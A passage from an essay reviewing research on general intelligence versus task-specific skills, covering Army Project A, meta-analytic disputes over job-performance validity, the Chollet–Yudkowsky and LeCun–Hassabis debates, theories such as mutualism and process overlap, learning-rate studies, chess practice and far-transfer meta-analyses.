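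*Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel* (Campbell and Zook, 1991) describes how researchers chose 19 occupations to represent the Army's 250 or more entry-level jobs. In 1985 they gave 9,500 soldiers in these jobs a long series of tests. The soldiers carried out parts of their work under observation and answered questions about it, and the researchers also collected ratings of their performance. In the next stage, the researchers tested more than 49,000 recruits as they entered the Army and later tested some of them again on the job. This second design is better for showing whether the first tests predict job performance, because the recruits took them before they had learned the work.

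The researchers distinguished five components of performance in the 1985 data: general soldiering skills, skills specific to the job, leadership and effort, personal discipline, and military bearing and fitness. *Project A Validity Results* (McHenry, Hough and colleagues, 1990) compared 24 predictor scores in nine of the jobs. Tests of cognitive, perceptual and motor ability best predicted proficiency at job tasks. Campbell and Zook report that temperament questionnaires improved prediction of the components the researchers called "will do", such as effort and discipline. The difference between "can do" and "will do" is close to the one between competence and motivation, and the Army needed different tests for the two.

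The highest figure comes from soldiers in their second tour of duty, whose test scores correlated at .69 with technical proficiency, according to the ASVAB page. That would account for 48% of the differences in their proficiency. The score combined several aptitude tests, so the correlation doesn't reflect general ability alone. The researchers also measured proficiency partly with tests of job knowledge, which may have given people who are good at tests an advantage that would matter less in the field.

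Project A is better evidence about goals than school results are, because the Army set the aims of the soldiers' work. Recruits may have enlisted for the pay or to get away from home, but the Army decided which vehicles they repaired, to what standard and for what purpose. Ability still predicted how well they did the work. People can evidently use a general ability for aims that someone else has set, and Yudkowsky assumes this in his example of people making paperclips for money. However, the soldiers had their own reasons to go along with the Army's aims, and they had trained for those aims. Project A did not test how well mechanics could use the same knowledge for an opposing aim, such as making a truck break down.

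### From .51 to .22

Psychologists disagree sharply about how much general ability matters in civilian jobs. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods and put the validity of general ability tests for job performance at .51. That summary has been cited more than 6,500 times, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), Schmidt and Hunter argued that general ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and how well they perform within it, and does so better than any other ability, trait or job experience.

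The .51 was an observed correlation after two corrections. One allows for errors in measuring performance. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and the noise in their ratings weakens any correlation with a test, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at .64, an observed .16 becomes .16 / √.64 = .20.

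The other correction, for range restriction, is the one in dispute. Suppose a company hires only applicants with high test scores. The people it hires differ little in their scores, so the differences in how well they work come mainly from other sources, and the test seems to predict less than it would have among all the applicants. (In the extreme case where everyone hired has the same score, the test can't predict anything.) If r is the correlation among those hired and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired, the correlation among all applicants is

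corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)).

If the observed correlation is .25 and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, the corrected correlation is (1.5 × .25) / √(1 + .0625 × 1.25) = .375 / 1.038, or about .36.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accepted the formula but objected to how researchers had used it, and admitted they had made the same mistake. In a predictive study, applicants take the test and researchers later see how well they perform, while in a concurrent study the people tested already have the job. Normally only a predictive study yields both of the standard deviations needed for U, but about 80% of the studies are concurrent, and researchers had been applying U from the predictive studies to all of them.

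The two kinds of study differ greatly in how much restriction to expect. If a company hires the top half of its applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants, and U is 1.67. In a concurrent study, however, the company almost certainly hired people another way, such as by interview. Sackett and colleagues found no other hiring method that correlated with ability tests much above .50. At that level, the standard deviation stays at 90% or more unless the company hires about one applicant in ten or fewer. U is then at most 1.11, which raises an observed correlation of .25 only to .28.

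Suppose 100 studies all observe a correlation of .25, and the right value of U is 1.5 in 20 of them and 1.1 in the other 80. Applying 1.5 to all of them gives a corrected correlation of .36, while correcting each group with its own value and then averaging across all 100 studies gives .29.

Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for estimating it, and their estimate for general ability was .31. A later meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), used only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was .16. Correcting for errors in the performance measures, and for range restriction in the predictive studies, raised it to .22.

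Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that test scores account for. The last column of the table converts each estimate into a probability for one person, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, and it gives 50% for a test whose scores are uncorrelated with performance.

| Estimate | Data | Validity | Variance explained | Above-average scorers who perform above average |
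|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | 20th century | .51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues (2022) | 20th century | .31 | 10% | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look* (2023) | 21st century | .22 | 5% | 57% |

An employer choosing among thousands of applicants can profit from odds of 57 to 43, but 5% is very little as a description of what makes a person competent at a job. The true validities in the 21st-century data also varied a good deal around the average, with a standard deviation of .11. If they follow a bell curve, about 80% of them lie between .08 and .36.

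### Replies in defence of general ability

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth disputed the advice not to correct concurrent studies, and Kulikowski (2023) sided with them in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*. He pointed out that Sackett had co-written a paper calling cognitive ability "the workhorse of employee selection", and asked why it should be so unlikely that the employees in these studies had been hired through ability tests. Even without a test, he argued, employers select for ability when they ask for degrees or hold interviews, and people tend to move into jobs that match their ability. He added that Schmidt and Hunter's .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, whereas the revised figure combines all levels. Because general ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs, he considered the two figures not comparable.

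Sackett and colleagues' calculations largely answer the point about degrees and interviews, because choosing people by something only loosely related to ability hardly narrows the range of ability among them. Kulikowski's point about drift is harder to answer. By the time people apply to be engineers, schooling and personal choice have already removed most of those who would have struggled. An employer can ignore this because it has to choose among applicants. But how far one ability serves many occupations depends on how people in general would do as engineers, and for that purpose even a perfectly corrected figure for applicants is probably too low. Nobody has a figure for the whole population, because no society assigns people to jobs at random.

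Estimates of how well general ability predicts job performance also depend on how performance is measured. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability and Aptitudes*, pooled a dozen studies that used objective work samples and found that general ability predicted performance on them much better than it predicted supervisors' ratings. Supervisors may be rating how pleasant or punctual someone is. Work samples and Project A's hands-on tests come closer to measuring competence, so the low estimates of job validity may understate how much general ability contributes to competence. However, Hunter's analysis is small and predates the dispute over corrections.

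The revised ranking of hiring methods gives some support to the view that competence is specific. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of .42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, and .40 for tests of job knowledge, compared with .31 for general ability. Measures designed for a particular job tended to do better than measures of broad traits. But an applicant who has never done the work can't take a test of job knowledge, and job knowledge itself correlates with general ability at .48. Kulikowski argues that this is because people with more general ability learn more about their jobs, and learn it faster. If he is right, a test of job knowledge partly measures the results of general ability.

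### Narrow abilities

If one ability serves every occupation, adding tests of narrower abilities should improve predictions of job performance very little, and researchers long thought this was true. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, suspected that this conclusion resulted from the choice of tests. Researchers had mostly studied the narrow abilities that correlate most highly with general ability, and tests of these add little because they largely measure the same thing. When Nye and colleagues included abilities less closely related to general ability in an updated meta-analysis, these added substantially to the prediction of task performance, training performance and how much people help the organisation beyond their formal duties.

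This weakens the claim that one general ability is all that matters, though Nye and colleagues still count cognitive ability among the best predictors of job performance. Each narrow ability is limited to a kind of mental work, but it can serve different goals. Someone unusually quick at comparing columns of figures could use that ability to catch errors in a company's accounts or to hide a theft in them.

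### Octopuses, coin flips and the Moon

Validities describe how people differ. If everyone had the same general ability, tests of it would have a validity of zero, but each person might still be able to learn law, farming and chess. AI researchers who argue about "general intelligence" are mostly asking how wide a range of problems a single mind can handle, which correlations between test scores don't settle.

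In a 2017 essay, François Chollet claimed that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. Like Goldfeder and colleagues later, he relied on the No Free Lunch theorem. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted the theorem but argued that it has little to do with our world, because it averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. The real world, he argued, is full of patterns, and some ways of learning pick up far more of them than others.

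He illustrated this with methods of predicting coin flips, which he ordered from narrow to general. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin that really does land heads 73% of the time, and bad for most others. Next comes Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails puts the chance of another head at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any flips, and at 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, someone using the rule does slightly worse at first than someone who knew the coin's bias from the start, but about as well within a couple of hundred flips. They will also do well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

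A person is even more general than Laplace's rule. If the flips go heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a 1/3 chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon sees the pattern and can predict each flip almost with certainty. Solomonoff induction is the most general. It is an ideal method that considers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those that short programs produce. No actual computer could carry it out, but it would eventually succeed with any pattern that a short program can describe. These learning methods lose little accuracy by being general, since even on flips with no pattern, none of them has to do much worse than guessing 50% every time.

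Yudkowsky thinks humans are general in this sense, though not absolutely so. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because people learned regularities on Earth that also hold on the Moon. Chollet had asked whether a human brain could control an octopus's body. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky allowed that the parts of the brain that control movement might be too specialised for that, but expected that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they have learned to drive cars and fly planes.

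The coin example shows that one method can be more general than another without being the best at everything, which is enough to answer the argument from the theorem. It doesn't show that human intelligence is one general method. A brain with many specialised parts might spot the same patterns, and the transfer studies give some reason to think that people learn many things piecemeal. The example is more helpful about goals. A gambler who has bet on heads and one who has bet on tails want the same forecast, and a better forecasting method improves both their chances of choosing well. Prediction is the part of intelligence where it is easiest to see why the same ability would serve opposite aims. Competence also includes practised ways of acting on a prediction, and those may be harder to redirect towards a different goal.

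Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis took up the argument again in December 2025, as *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (The Decoder, 2025) reports. LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he thought that human brains and the large models behind current AI systems come close to being Turing machines, idealised computers that could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. He argued that such a system could in theory learn anything computable.

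This argument proves less than it seems to, because even a very simple programmable computer has the same theoretical reach. It also can't explain why people have learned so much in the limited time they have. Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could have invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. LeCun's point about how poorly people play chess doesn't weaken this argument, because people can invent a game without being able to play it perfectly.

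The two men may not be far apart on goals. The Decoder reports that on the same podcast LeCun dismissed the fear that a highly intelligent machine would want to dominate people, arguing that intelligence and the wish to dominate are "two different things". He evidently thinks intelligence can be separate from what its owner wants even if it isn't general.

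## The view that the learner is general and the skills are specific

One way to accept both findings is to hold that people bring a broad capacity to learn to whatever they take up, but acquire skills that are useful mainly for what they practised. This suggests that competence would depend partly on old goals, while the ability to learn would be available for any goal. For example, a chess master who decides to lose might find that some winning habits no longer help, but would still be able to learn new ones.

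### Change in a person and differences between people

Transfer studies measure change within a person, while correlations between test scores measure differences between people. A hypothetical example shows that the two can vary independently.

Suppose every task loads .55 on *g*, so that any two tasks correlate at .55 × .55, or about .30. Scores on each task average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Ann's general ability is one standard deviation above average and Ben's is one below, and both score exactly what their general ability predicts. Everyone then practises task A and improves at it by two standard deviations, but nobody improves at task B.

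| | Task A before | Task A after | Task B before | Task B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | .55 | 2.55 | .55 | .55 |
| **Ben** | −.55 | 1.45 | −.55 | −.55 |

Ann is still ahead of Ben by 1.10 on both tasks. Since everyone's score on A rose by the same amount, the correlation between A and B is still .30. A psychologist who tested the whole population would find the same general factor as before, but would find no transfer in a transfer study. Practice also took Ben well past Ann's original score on A, so it can matter more than general ability for how well someone does a particular task.

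Real practice doesn't help everyone equally, and this can change the correlation between A and B even when there is no transfer to B. If a random half of the people practise A and the rest do not, the correlation across the whole population falls to .21, because practice is another source of differences in A. If everyone practises, but each extra standard deviation of general ability adds half a standard deviation to the gain in A, the correlation rises to .43.

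According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, chess players' overall cognitive ability is about half a standard deviation higher than that of people who don't play, and stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones on reasoning, speed, memory and knowledge. These differences don't necessarily mean that chess improves cognitive ability. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out that people with more ability may be more likely to take up chess and excel at it.

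Average learning curves can mislead in a similar way. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, pupils got 65.6% right on their first practice of a pitch and 72.7% on their thirtieth. Pupils reached a thirtieth practice in only about 12% of cases, so part of the late improvement may come from differences between pupils who kept practicing and those who stopped.

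The constructed example shows that the two records are compatible, but it assumes a general factor. The meaning of that factor is still "very much up for debate", according to the Cambridge researcher Rogier Kievit in a press release from the Association for Psychological Science (2017). This matters because a person can apply the factor to a new goal only if it is an actual capacity rather than a statistical average.

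### Investment theory

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. In Cattell's investment theory, people acquire crystallised intelligence by investing fluid intelligence, time and effort in particular subjects.

A much simplified version treats knowledge as fluid ability multiplied by hours of study. Someone with a fluid ability of 1.2 who spends 100 hours on French and 50 on physics ends up with 120 units of French and 60 of physics. Someone with a fluid ability of 0.8 who studies for the same hours gets 80 and 40. The first person is better at both subjects, even though studying French adds nothing to knowledge of physics. If the second person had swapped the hours, they would have 80 units of physics, more than the first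 person's 60. Spearman had explained the weak correlations among university students in much the same way.

In this theory the general factor reflects a real component of the mind, fluid intelligence, which people can invest in anything. Of the theories that combine the evidence on transfer with the evidence on general ability, it gives the most support to the view that ability is separable from goals. A person with a new goal can invest fluid intelligence in learning whatever the goal requires. But this takes time, and knowledge already acquired remains specific to its subject. A chess master who wants to lose can still use knowledge of chess, while one who wants to cure a disease has to start learning medicine.

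The theory fits the finding that scores on mental tests at age 11 predict examination results at 16. Other theories also predict this, including some in which general ability does not exist.

### Mutualism

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed one of these in 2006. They borrowed a model from ecology in which species help each other to grow, and applied it to mental processes such as memory and reasoning. For each process *i*, the model is

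dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summing over every other process *j*.

Here xᵢ is the current level of the process, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on a person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much process *j* helps process *i*. In words, the growth of a process equals its own growth, which slows as it nears its limit, plus the help it gets from the others. Growth stops when

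xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose there are only two processes, each with a limit of 10, and M is .15 in both directions. Both settle at about 11.8. If a person's limit for the first process is 14, that process settles at 15.9 and the second at 12.4, although the second's limit is still 10. Across many people whose two limits vary independently and by the same amount, the final levels correlate at 2M / (1 + M²), or about .29. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find a common factor, *g*, but in mutualism it is a summary of many components, and no single ability produces it.

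Unlike the constructed example, mutualism implies some transfer. With 16 processes that all strengthen each other equally, an M of about .04 is enough to produce correlations of .30. A lasting gain of two standard deviations in one process then raises each of the others by about 0.2. A study needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so many transfer studies would miss it. If training raises a process without changing its limit, the gain fades, and so does its effect on the others. Practice at a task also may not improve any basic process, as when SF learned to code digits as running times.

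Kievit and colleagues looked for this kind of mutual help by twice testing the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this result, but the study was observational, so something else, such as better schooling, could have improved both abilities.

If mutualism is right, nobody has a general ability that they can apply to a new goal. But a person who takes up a new goal still has memory, reasoning and other processes, each somewhat stronger because of the rest. Whether competence can be separated from goals then depends on whether these processes can be used for other goals.

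### Process overlap

According to Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016), any test uses many mental processes, and two tests correlate if they use some of the same ones. Suppose each test depends equally on 20 independent processes. If two tests share six of them, they correlate at 6/20, or .30.

This general idea is about a century old. Kovacs and Conway add that the most widely shared processes are executive ones, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. They also argue that strength in one kind of process can't fully make up for weakness in another. In a simplified version with two kinds of process, the chance of solving a verbal problem is the chance of meeting its executive demands times the chance of meeting its verbal demands. Someone with a 50% chance on the first and 90% on the second solves 45% of such problems. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to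 50%. Weak executive processes therefore lower a person's scores on many tests at once.

Process overlap theory easily fits the transfer record. Practice that improves only the 14 processes task A does not share with task B raises scores on A alone, while practice that improves the six shared processes raises scores on both. Thorndike explained transfer by shared elements, and process overlap theory uses much the same idea to explain why people who do well at A tend to do well at B even without training.

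Kovacs and Conway regard *g* as a summary, much as a price index summarises many prices without being one of them. But the executive processes in their theory are real components that people use in many activities, and they seem suited to more than one goal. For example, keeping a goal in mind while ignoring distractions is presumably as useful to someone trying to lose at chess as to someone trying to win.

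All three theories can explain a correlation of .30, so researchers cannot tell from correlations between tests which theory is right. They also cannot tell from these correlations whether people with more general ability learn faster, and have to follow people as they learn to find out.

### Differences in how fast students learn

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students in 27 sets of data. The students were learning mathematics, languages, science or computing through online courses, educational games and tutoring programs, at levels from primary school to university. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe the statistical model. For each student and skill, it has the form

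log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. They are 0 at 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. The students typically started at about 65% and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. The table compares students at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| | Attempts needed, lower student | Attempts needed, higher student |
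|---|---|---|
| **Ranked by starting level** | about 13 | about 4 |
| **Ranked by learning rate** | about 8 | about 7 |

If general ability were mainly speed of learning, the second row should show a much bigger gap. Koedinger and colleagues concluded that differences in achievement come from differences in the opportunity to learn. Their results count against the idea that some people learn much faster than others. Learning rates also varied far more from skill to skill than from student to student. The results do support the idea that learners are general in one sense, since nearly everyone improved with practice in a wide range of subjects.

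Other researchers found similar patterns. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, reported strong support in data from over 15,000 students, though all three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring program. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course. Students' initial knowledge varied with their preparation in mathematics, but their learning rate barely depended on it.

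There are good reasons to doubt that learning rates are so similar. Students had often read or listened to an explanation before they began to practise. Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that someone who learns more from the explanation may need far less practice and still get the same learning rate. The model would then count the benefits of quick learning as a higher starting level. The students also worked in unusually good conditions. The researchers note in a Carnegie Mellon University article that the students were answering questions and getting immediate feedback. Slower learners may fall further behind when they have to work out for themselves what they got wrong.

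Lee and colleagues found a more technical problem by fitting the same model to 26 of the 27 sets of data. The model draws a straight line through each student's progress, but real progress usually slows down. A line through someone's first five attempts therefore tends to be steeper than a line through 300 attempts. Students who master a skill quickly often stop early because the program moves them on, so the model compares different stretches of the learning curve. In one online course, only 16% of the practice sequences ran to more than ten attempts, but these made up 80% of the data.

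When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates grew in 18 of the 20 datasets they could compare, typically by 118%. The spread in starting levels barely changed. They do not claim to have found the true spread in learning rates, because the first ten attempts are also a selection from the data.

Even in the original estimates, learning rates can differ considerably in relative terms. With all the data, the typical rate is about .09 and the standard deviation about .025. A student one standard deviation above average would then gain about .115 per attempt, nearly 1.8 times as much as the .065 gained by a student one standard deviation below. The difference in the number of attempts needed to reach 80% looks small because most students start not far from that level. It could become large in a subject that takes years.

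### Intelligence and practice in chess

Researchers can study chess players over much longer periods, because official ratings record how well people play over decades. *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues, 2019) followed chess players through their careers. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. If this is right, chess resembles the version of the constructed example in which abler people gain more from practice and the correlation rises to .43. A general learner whose investments produce specific skills would show this pattern.

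The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, a critique on a chess news site, the statistician Bruno Wiesend (2022) writes that the study covered 90 Austrian players with ratings from 1994 to 2016, but they had taken intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004. The researchers measured practice by tournament games played each year, which leaves out study at home.

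His main objection is that the analysis did not account for each player's own level of skill across their ratings, so it could confuse differences between players with changes in a player. For example, strong players may enter more tournaments because they enjoy winning, even if playing more doesn't make them stronger. Wiesend ran a similar analysis on 90 German players and found that those who played more games had higher ratings. When he allowed for each player's own level, extra games made a moderate difference in youth and none in adulthood.

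The journal rejected Wiesend's manuscript without detailed review. His German data included no intelligence scores, so he could not show that the benefit of intelligence also disappears. But the objection is serious, because the claim that intelligent people gain more from practice is about change within players.

A meta-analysis of 19 studies with about 1,800 people, reported by PsyPost, also found a connection between intelligence and chess skill. However, *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, found no significant benefit from intelligence among 23 elite young players. If anything, the more intelligent ones tended to be weaker. Selection could explain this. A less intelligent child needs more of something else, such as practice, to get into an elite group, so intelligence and skill may be unrelated within the group even if intelligence helps children in general.

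The kind of intelligence also matters. Roland Grabner, one of Vaci's co-authors, told the University of Graz that numerical intelligence helped most, apparently because it helps players calculate moves, while visual-spatial thinking hardly mattered. This suggests that a fairly narrow ability may account for much of the benefit of intelligence.

### How much hours of practice explain

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued in 1993 that differences between experts and other people come mainly from deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed to improve performance. In his study of violinists, the best group had practised more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 4,600 for the least accomplished.

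*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 people. Practice and performance correlated at .35, so practice accounted for 12% of the variance in performance. It accounted for 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions, although the last figure comes from only 321 people. Practice accounted for 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past practice, but only 5% in studies that logged practice as it happened.

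These figures describe differences between people, not how much practice improves anyone. In the constructed example, practice raises every score on task A by two standard deviations but explains none of the differences in A, because everyone practises equally. If a randomly chosen half practise instead, the same training explains 50% of the differences. Practice transformed SF's memory for digits, whatever share of the variance between people it explains. The other 88% also includes the effects of teaching, luck and measurement error, so it isn't a measure of talent.

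Some kinds of practice also produce more improvement per hour than others. Ericsson objected that many of the pooled studies counted activities outside his definition of deliberate practice, and that practice explains considerably more of the variation in performance in studies that fit the definition. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, which records their activity. They spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement for the time spent. The players chose their own activities, so the more motivated ones may have chosen to study.

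Still, practice probably can't fully explain performance at the highest level. *Checkmate to deliberate practice* notes that Magnus Carlsen dominated the next ten chess players in the world, even though they had had, on average, at least 6.6 more years to practise.

But early success is also an unreliable measure of the learner. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on more than 34,000 top performers, including Nobel laureates, composers, Olympic champions and chess players. According to Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*, they found that the most promising children rarely reached the top of their field as adults. This may be partly because there are many promising children and very few places at the top. Even so, someone who learns fast at ten may not keep doing so.

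### Preparation for future learning

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that earlier learning can make people better at learning something new, and that standard transfer tests miss this because they don't let people consult books, get advice or try again. They called this benefit "preparation for future learning".

*Learning and Transfer* describes an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which three groups of college students studied a theory of memory and then tried to predict the results of a new memory experiment. The first group read and summarised a text, then heard a lecture. The second compared simplified data from earlier experiments before hearing the same lecture. The third spent twice as long on the data but heard no lecture. The second group predicted the results much better than the other two.

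The second group's results show that working with the data prepared students to understand the lecture. An ordinary savings measure could also detect this benefit, but a test of the third group alone would suggest that the work was of little use.

Bransford and Schwartz also described a comparison of fifth-graders and college students who drew up plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups' plans were poor. But when asked what they would need to find out, the children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about the ecosystems that eagles depend on. The college students knew little about eagles but had a better idea of what to learn. They were also much older and had been admitted to college, so their education may not explain all of the difference.

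Prior learning can also help people adjust when a task changes. In another experiment from the same chapter, first reported in 1908, children threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Those who had heard an explanation of how water bends light did no better than the rest at first. When the experimenters moved the target to 4 inches, these children did much better, because they understood why the target was not where it seemed to be.

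These experiments support the view that transfer often means learning faster. They also count against sharply dividing a general learner from specific skills, because part of what made the students better learners was specific to one subject. Comparing data from memory experiments prepared them for a lecture on memory, but there is no reason to think it would have helped with a lecture on French grammar. A learner's abilities therefore include broad processes such as reasoning and a great deal of knowledge about particular subjects.

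This knowledge could be useful for goals it was never used for before. A chess master might at first do badly at forcing an opponent to win, but do very well after a lesson.

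## Whether training one skill ever raises broad ability

If people use memory, attention and reasoning in almost everything they do, improving one of these should help them almost everywhere. Companies that sell brain-training games rely on this idea, as do schools that teach chess hoping to improve mathematics results. If competence is instead a collection of task-specific skills, training should help only with tasks that share elements with the trained one. Mutualism and process overlap theory both allow for some wider benefit.

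In a 2010 experiment, 11,430 people trained online several times a week for six weeks. They got better at the tasks they practised, but the researchers found no sign that this helped with untrained tasks, even closely related ones. Six weeks of online exercises is not much training, though, and many other researchers have tried longer or more demanding programmes.

### Control groups

Researchers usually report the effect of training in standard deviations. They subtract the control group's gain from the trained group's gain and divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores before training. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of .20 is three IQ points.

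The measured effect of training depends heavily on what the control group does. Suppose children who take up an instrument go from 100 to 106 on an IQ test, while a passive control group, which carries on as usual, goes from 100 to 102 because the test is easier the second time. The effect is (6 − 2) / 15, or .27 standard deviations. But any exciting new activity might make children try harder on the second test. Researchers can check this with an active control group, which takes up a different new activity, such as a sport. If that group goes from 100 to 105, the effect specific to music is only (6 − 5) / 15, or .07.

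*Does Far Transfer Exist?*, by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, pooled experiments in which children learned chess, learned music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The experiments measured the children's other cognitive skills and their performance in school subjects.

| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
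|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | .34 | not given | .10 (one study) |
| **Music** | .16 | .25 | .03 |
| **Working memory** | .12 | .18 | .05 |

Working-memory training improved children's scores on other memory tests by almost as much against active controls (.44) as against passive ones (.46). If the active controls' activities had themselves been good training for the mind, this near transfer should have shrunk too, so that probably isn't the reason for the fall in the table.

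The chess figure is the largest in the table and has the weakest support. Sala and Gobet later reanalyzed the chess studies with other colleagues. They excluded 18 of the original 24, mostly because the children had chosen to take part, had taken no test beforehand, or had only filled in questionnaires. They also added three studies, and the effect dropped to .13.

### Missing studies

Pooled results can also be too high because journals prefer to publish positive findings, especially when studies are small. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues found in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that the typical study had about 20 people in each group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about .90, which would be an enormous gain in intelligence. Detecting an effect of .30 with the same reliability requires about 175 people in each group. So when a small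 study reports a significant gain, luck has probably exaggerated it, and similar studies without such luck may never have been published.

One way to correct for this is to check whether less precise studies report larger effects. Suppose studies with standard errors of .30, .20 and .10 find average effects of .30, .20 and .10, respectively. A straight line through these points reaches an effect of zero when the standard error is zero, which suggests that a perfectly precise study would find no effect. Sala and colleagues used this method and several others.

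They applied these corrections to earlier meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people, then combined the results in a second-order meta-analysis. The far-transfer column below pools training in working memory, video games, music, chess and exergames (video games that involve physical exercise).

| Studies included | Near transfer: working-memory training to other memory tests | Far transfer: all programmes |
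|---|---|---|
| **All control groups** | .30 | .12 |
| **All control groups, corrected for missing studies** | .21 | .04 |
| **Active control groups only** | .24 | .04 |
| **Active control groups only, corrected** | .19 | .00 |

They concluded that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition". They also doubted that the near transfer reflects better memory, because people may simply have learned how to approach tests of that kind. Similarly, SF's practice with digits did not improve his memory for consonants.

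Many researchers in the field object to averages like these. According to Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, a group of 48 researchers argued in 2019 that each programme is different and will therefore have its own pattern of effects. On this view, an average of zero could hide some programmes that work. Gobet and Sala reply with an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer simulated 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. It drew all the results at random from a population in which the correlation was always .33, yet the correlations range from −.10 to .56, and 19 are significant. Readers can find plausible patterns in these results, such as a stronger link in large organisations, even though chance produced all the differences. Sala and colleagues found that the differences between training programmes were likewise no larger than chance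 would produce.

The exact zero is partly a matter of judgement, because Sala and colleagues usually chose the estimate closest to zero when the corrections gave no clear evidence of a positive effect. The comparison with active controls does not depend on this choice. Pooling all of those studies without any correction gives an effect of .03 (confidence interval .00 to .07), and even the top of that range is only about one IQ point.

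An effect this small would still be compatible with mutualism. In the earlier example with 16 processes, the others gained about a tenth as much as the trained one. Working-memory training improves other memory tests by only about 0.2, so the gain elsewhere would be about 0.02. That is too small for these studies to distinguish from zero. The analysis also used only tests taken immediately after training, so it provides little evidence about savings.

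### The dispute over music

In 2020 Sala and Gobet published a larger analysis of music lessons, with 54 studies and 6,984 participants aged 3 to 16. The overall effect was .18, but only .06 in studies with active control groups. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and found that some of the active control groups had practised the skill being tested. In 18 of the comparisons, for example, the control children had trained in recognising and manipulating the sounds of words, and were then tested on it. If children who learned the violin do as well on such a test as children who trained for it, the measured effect of music is zero, even if the violin lessons helped a good deal.

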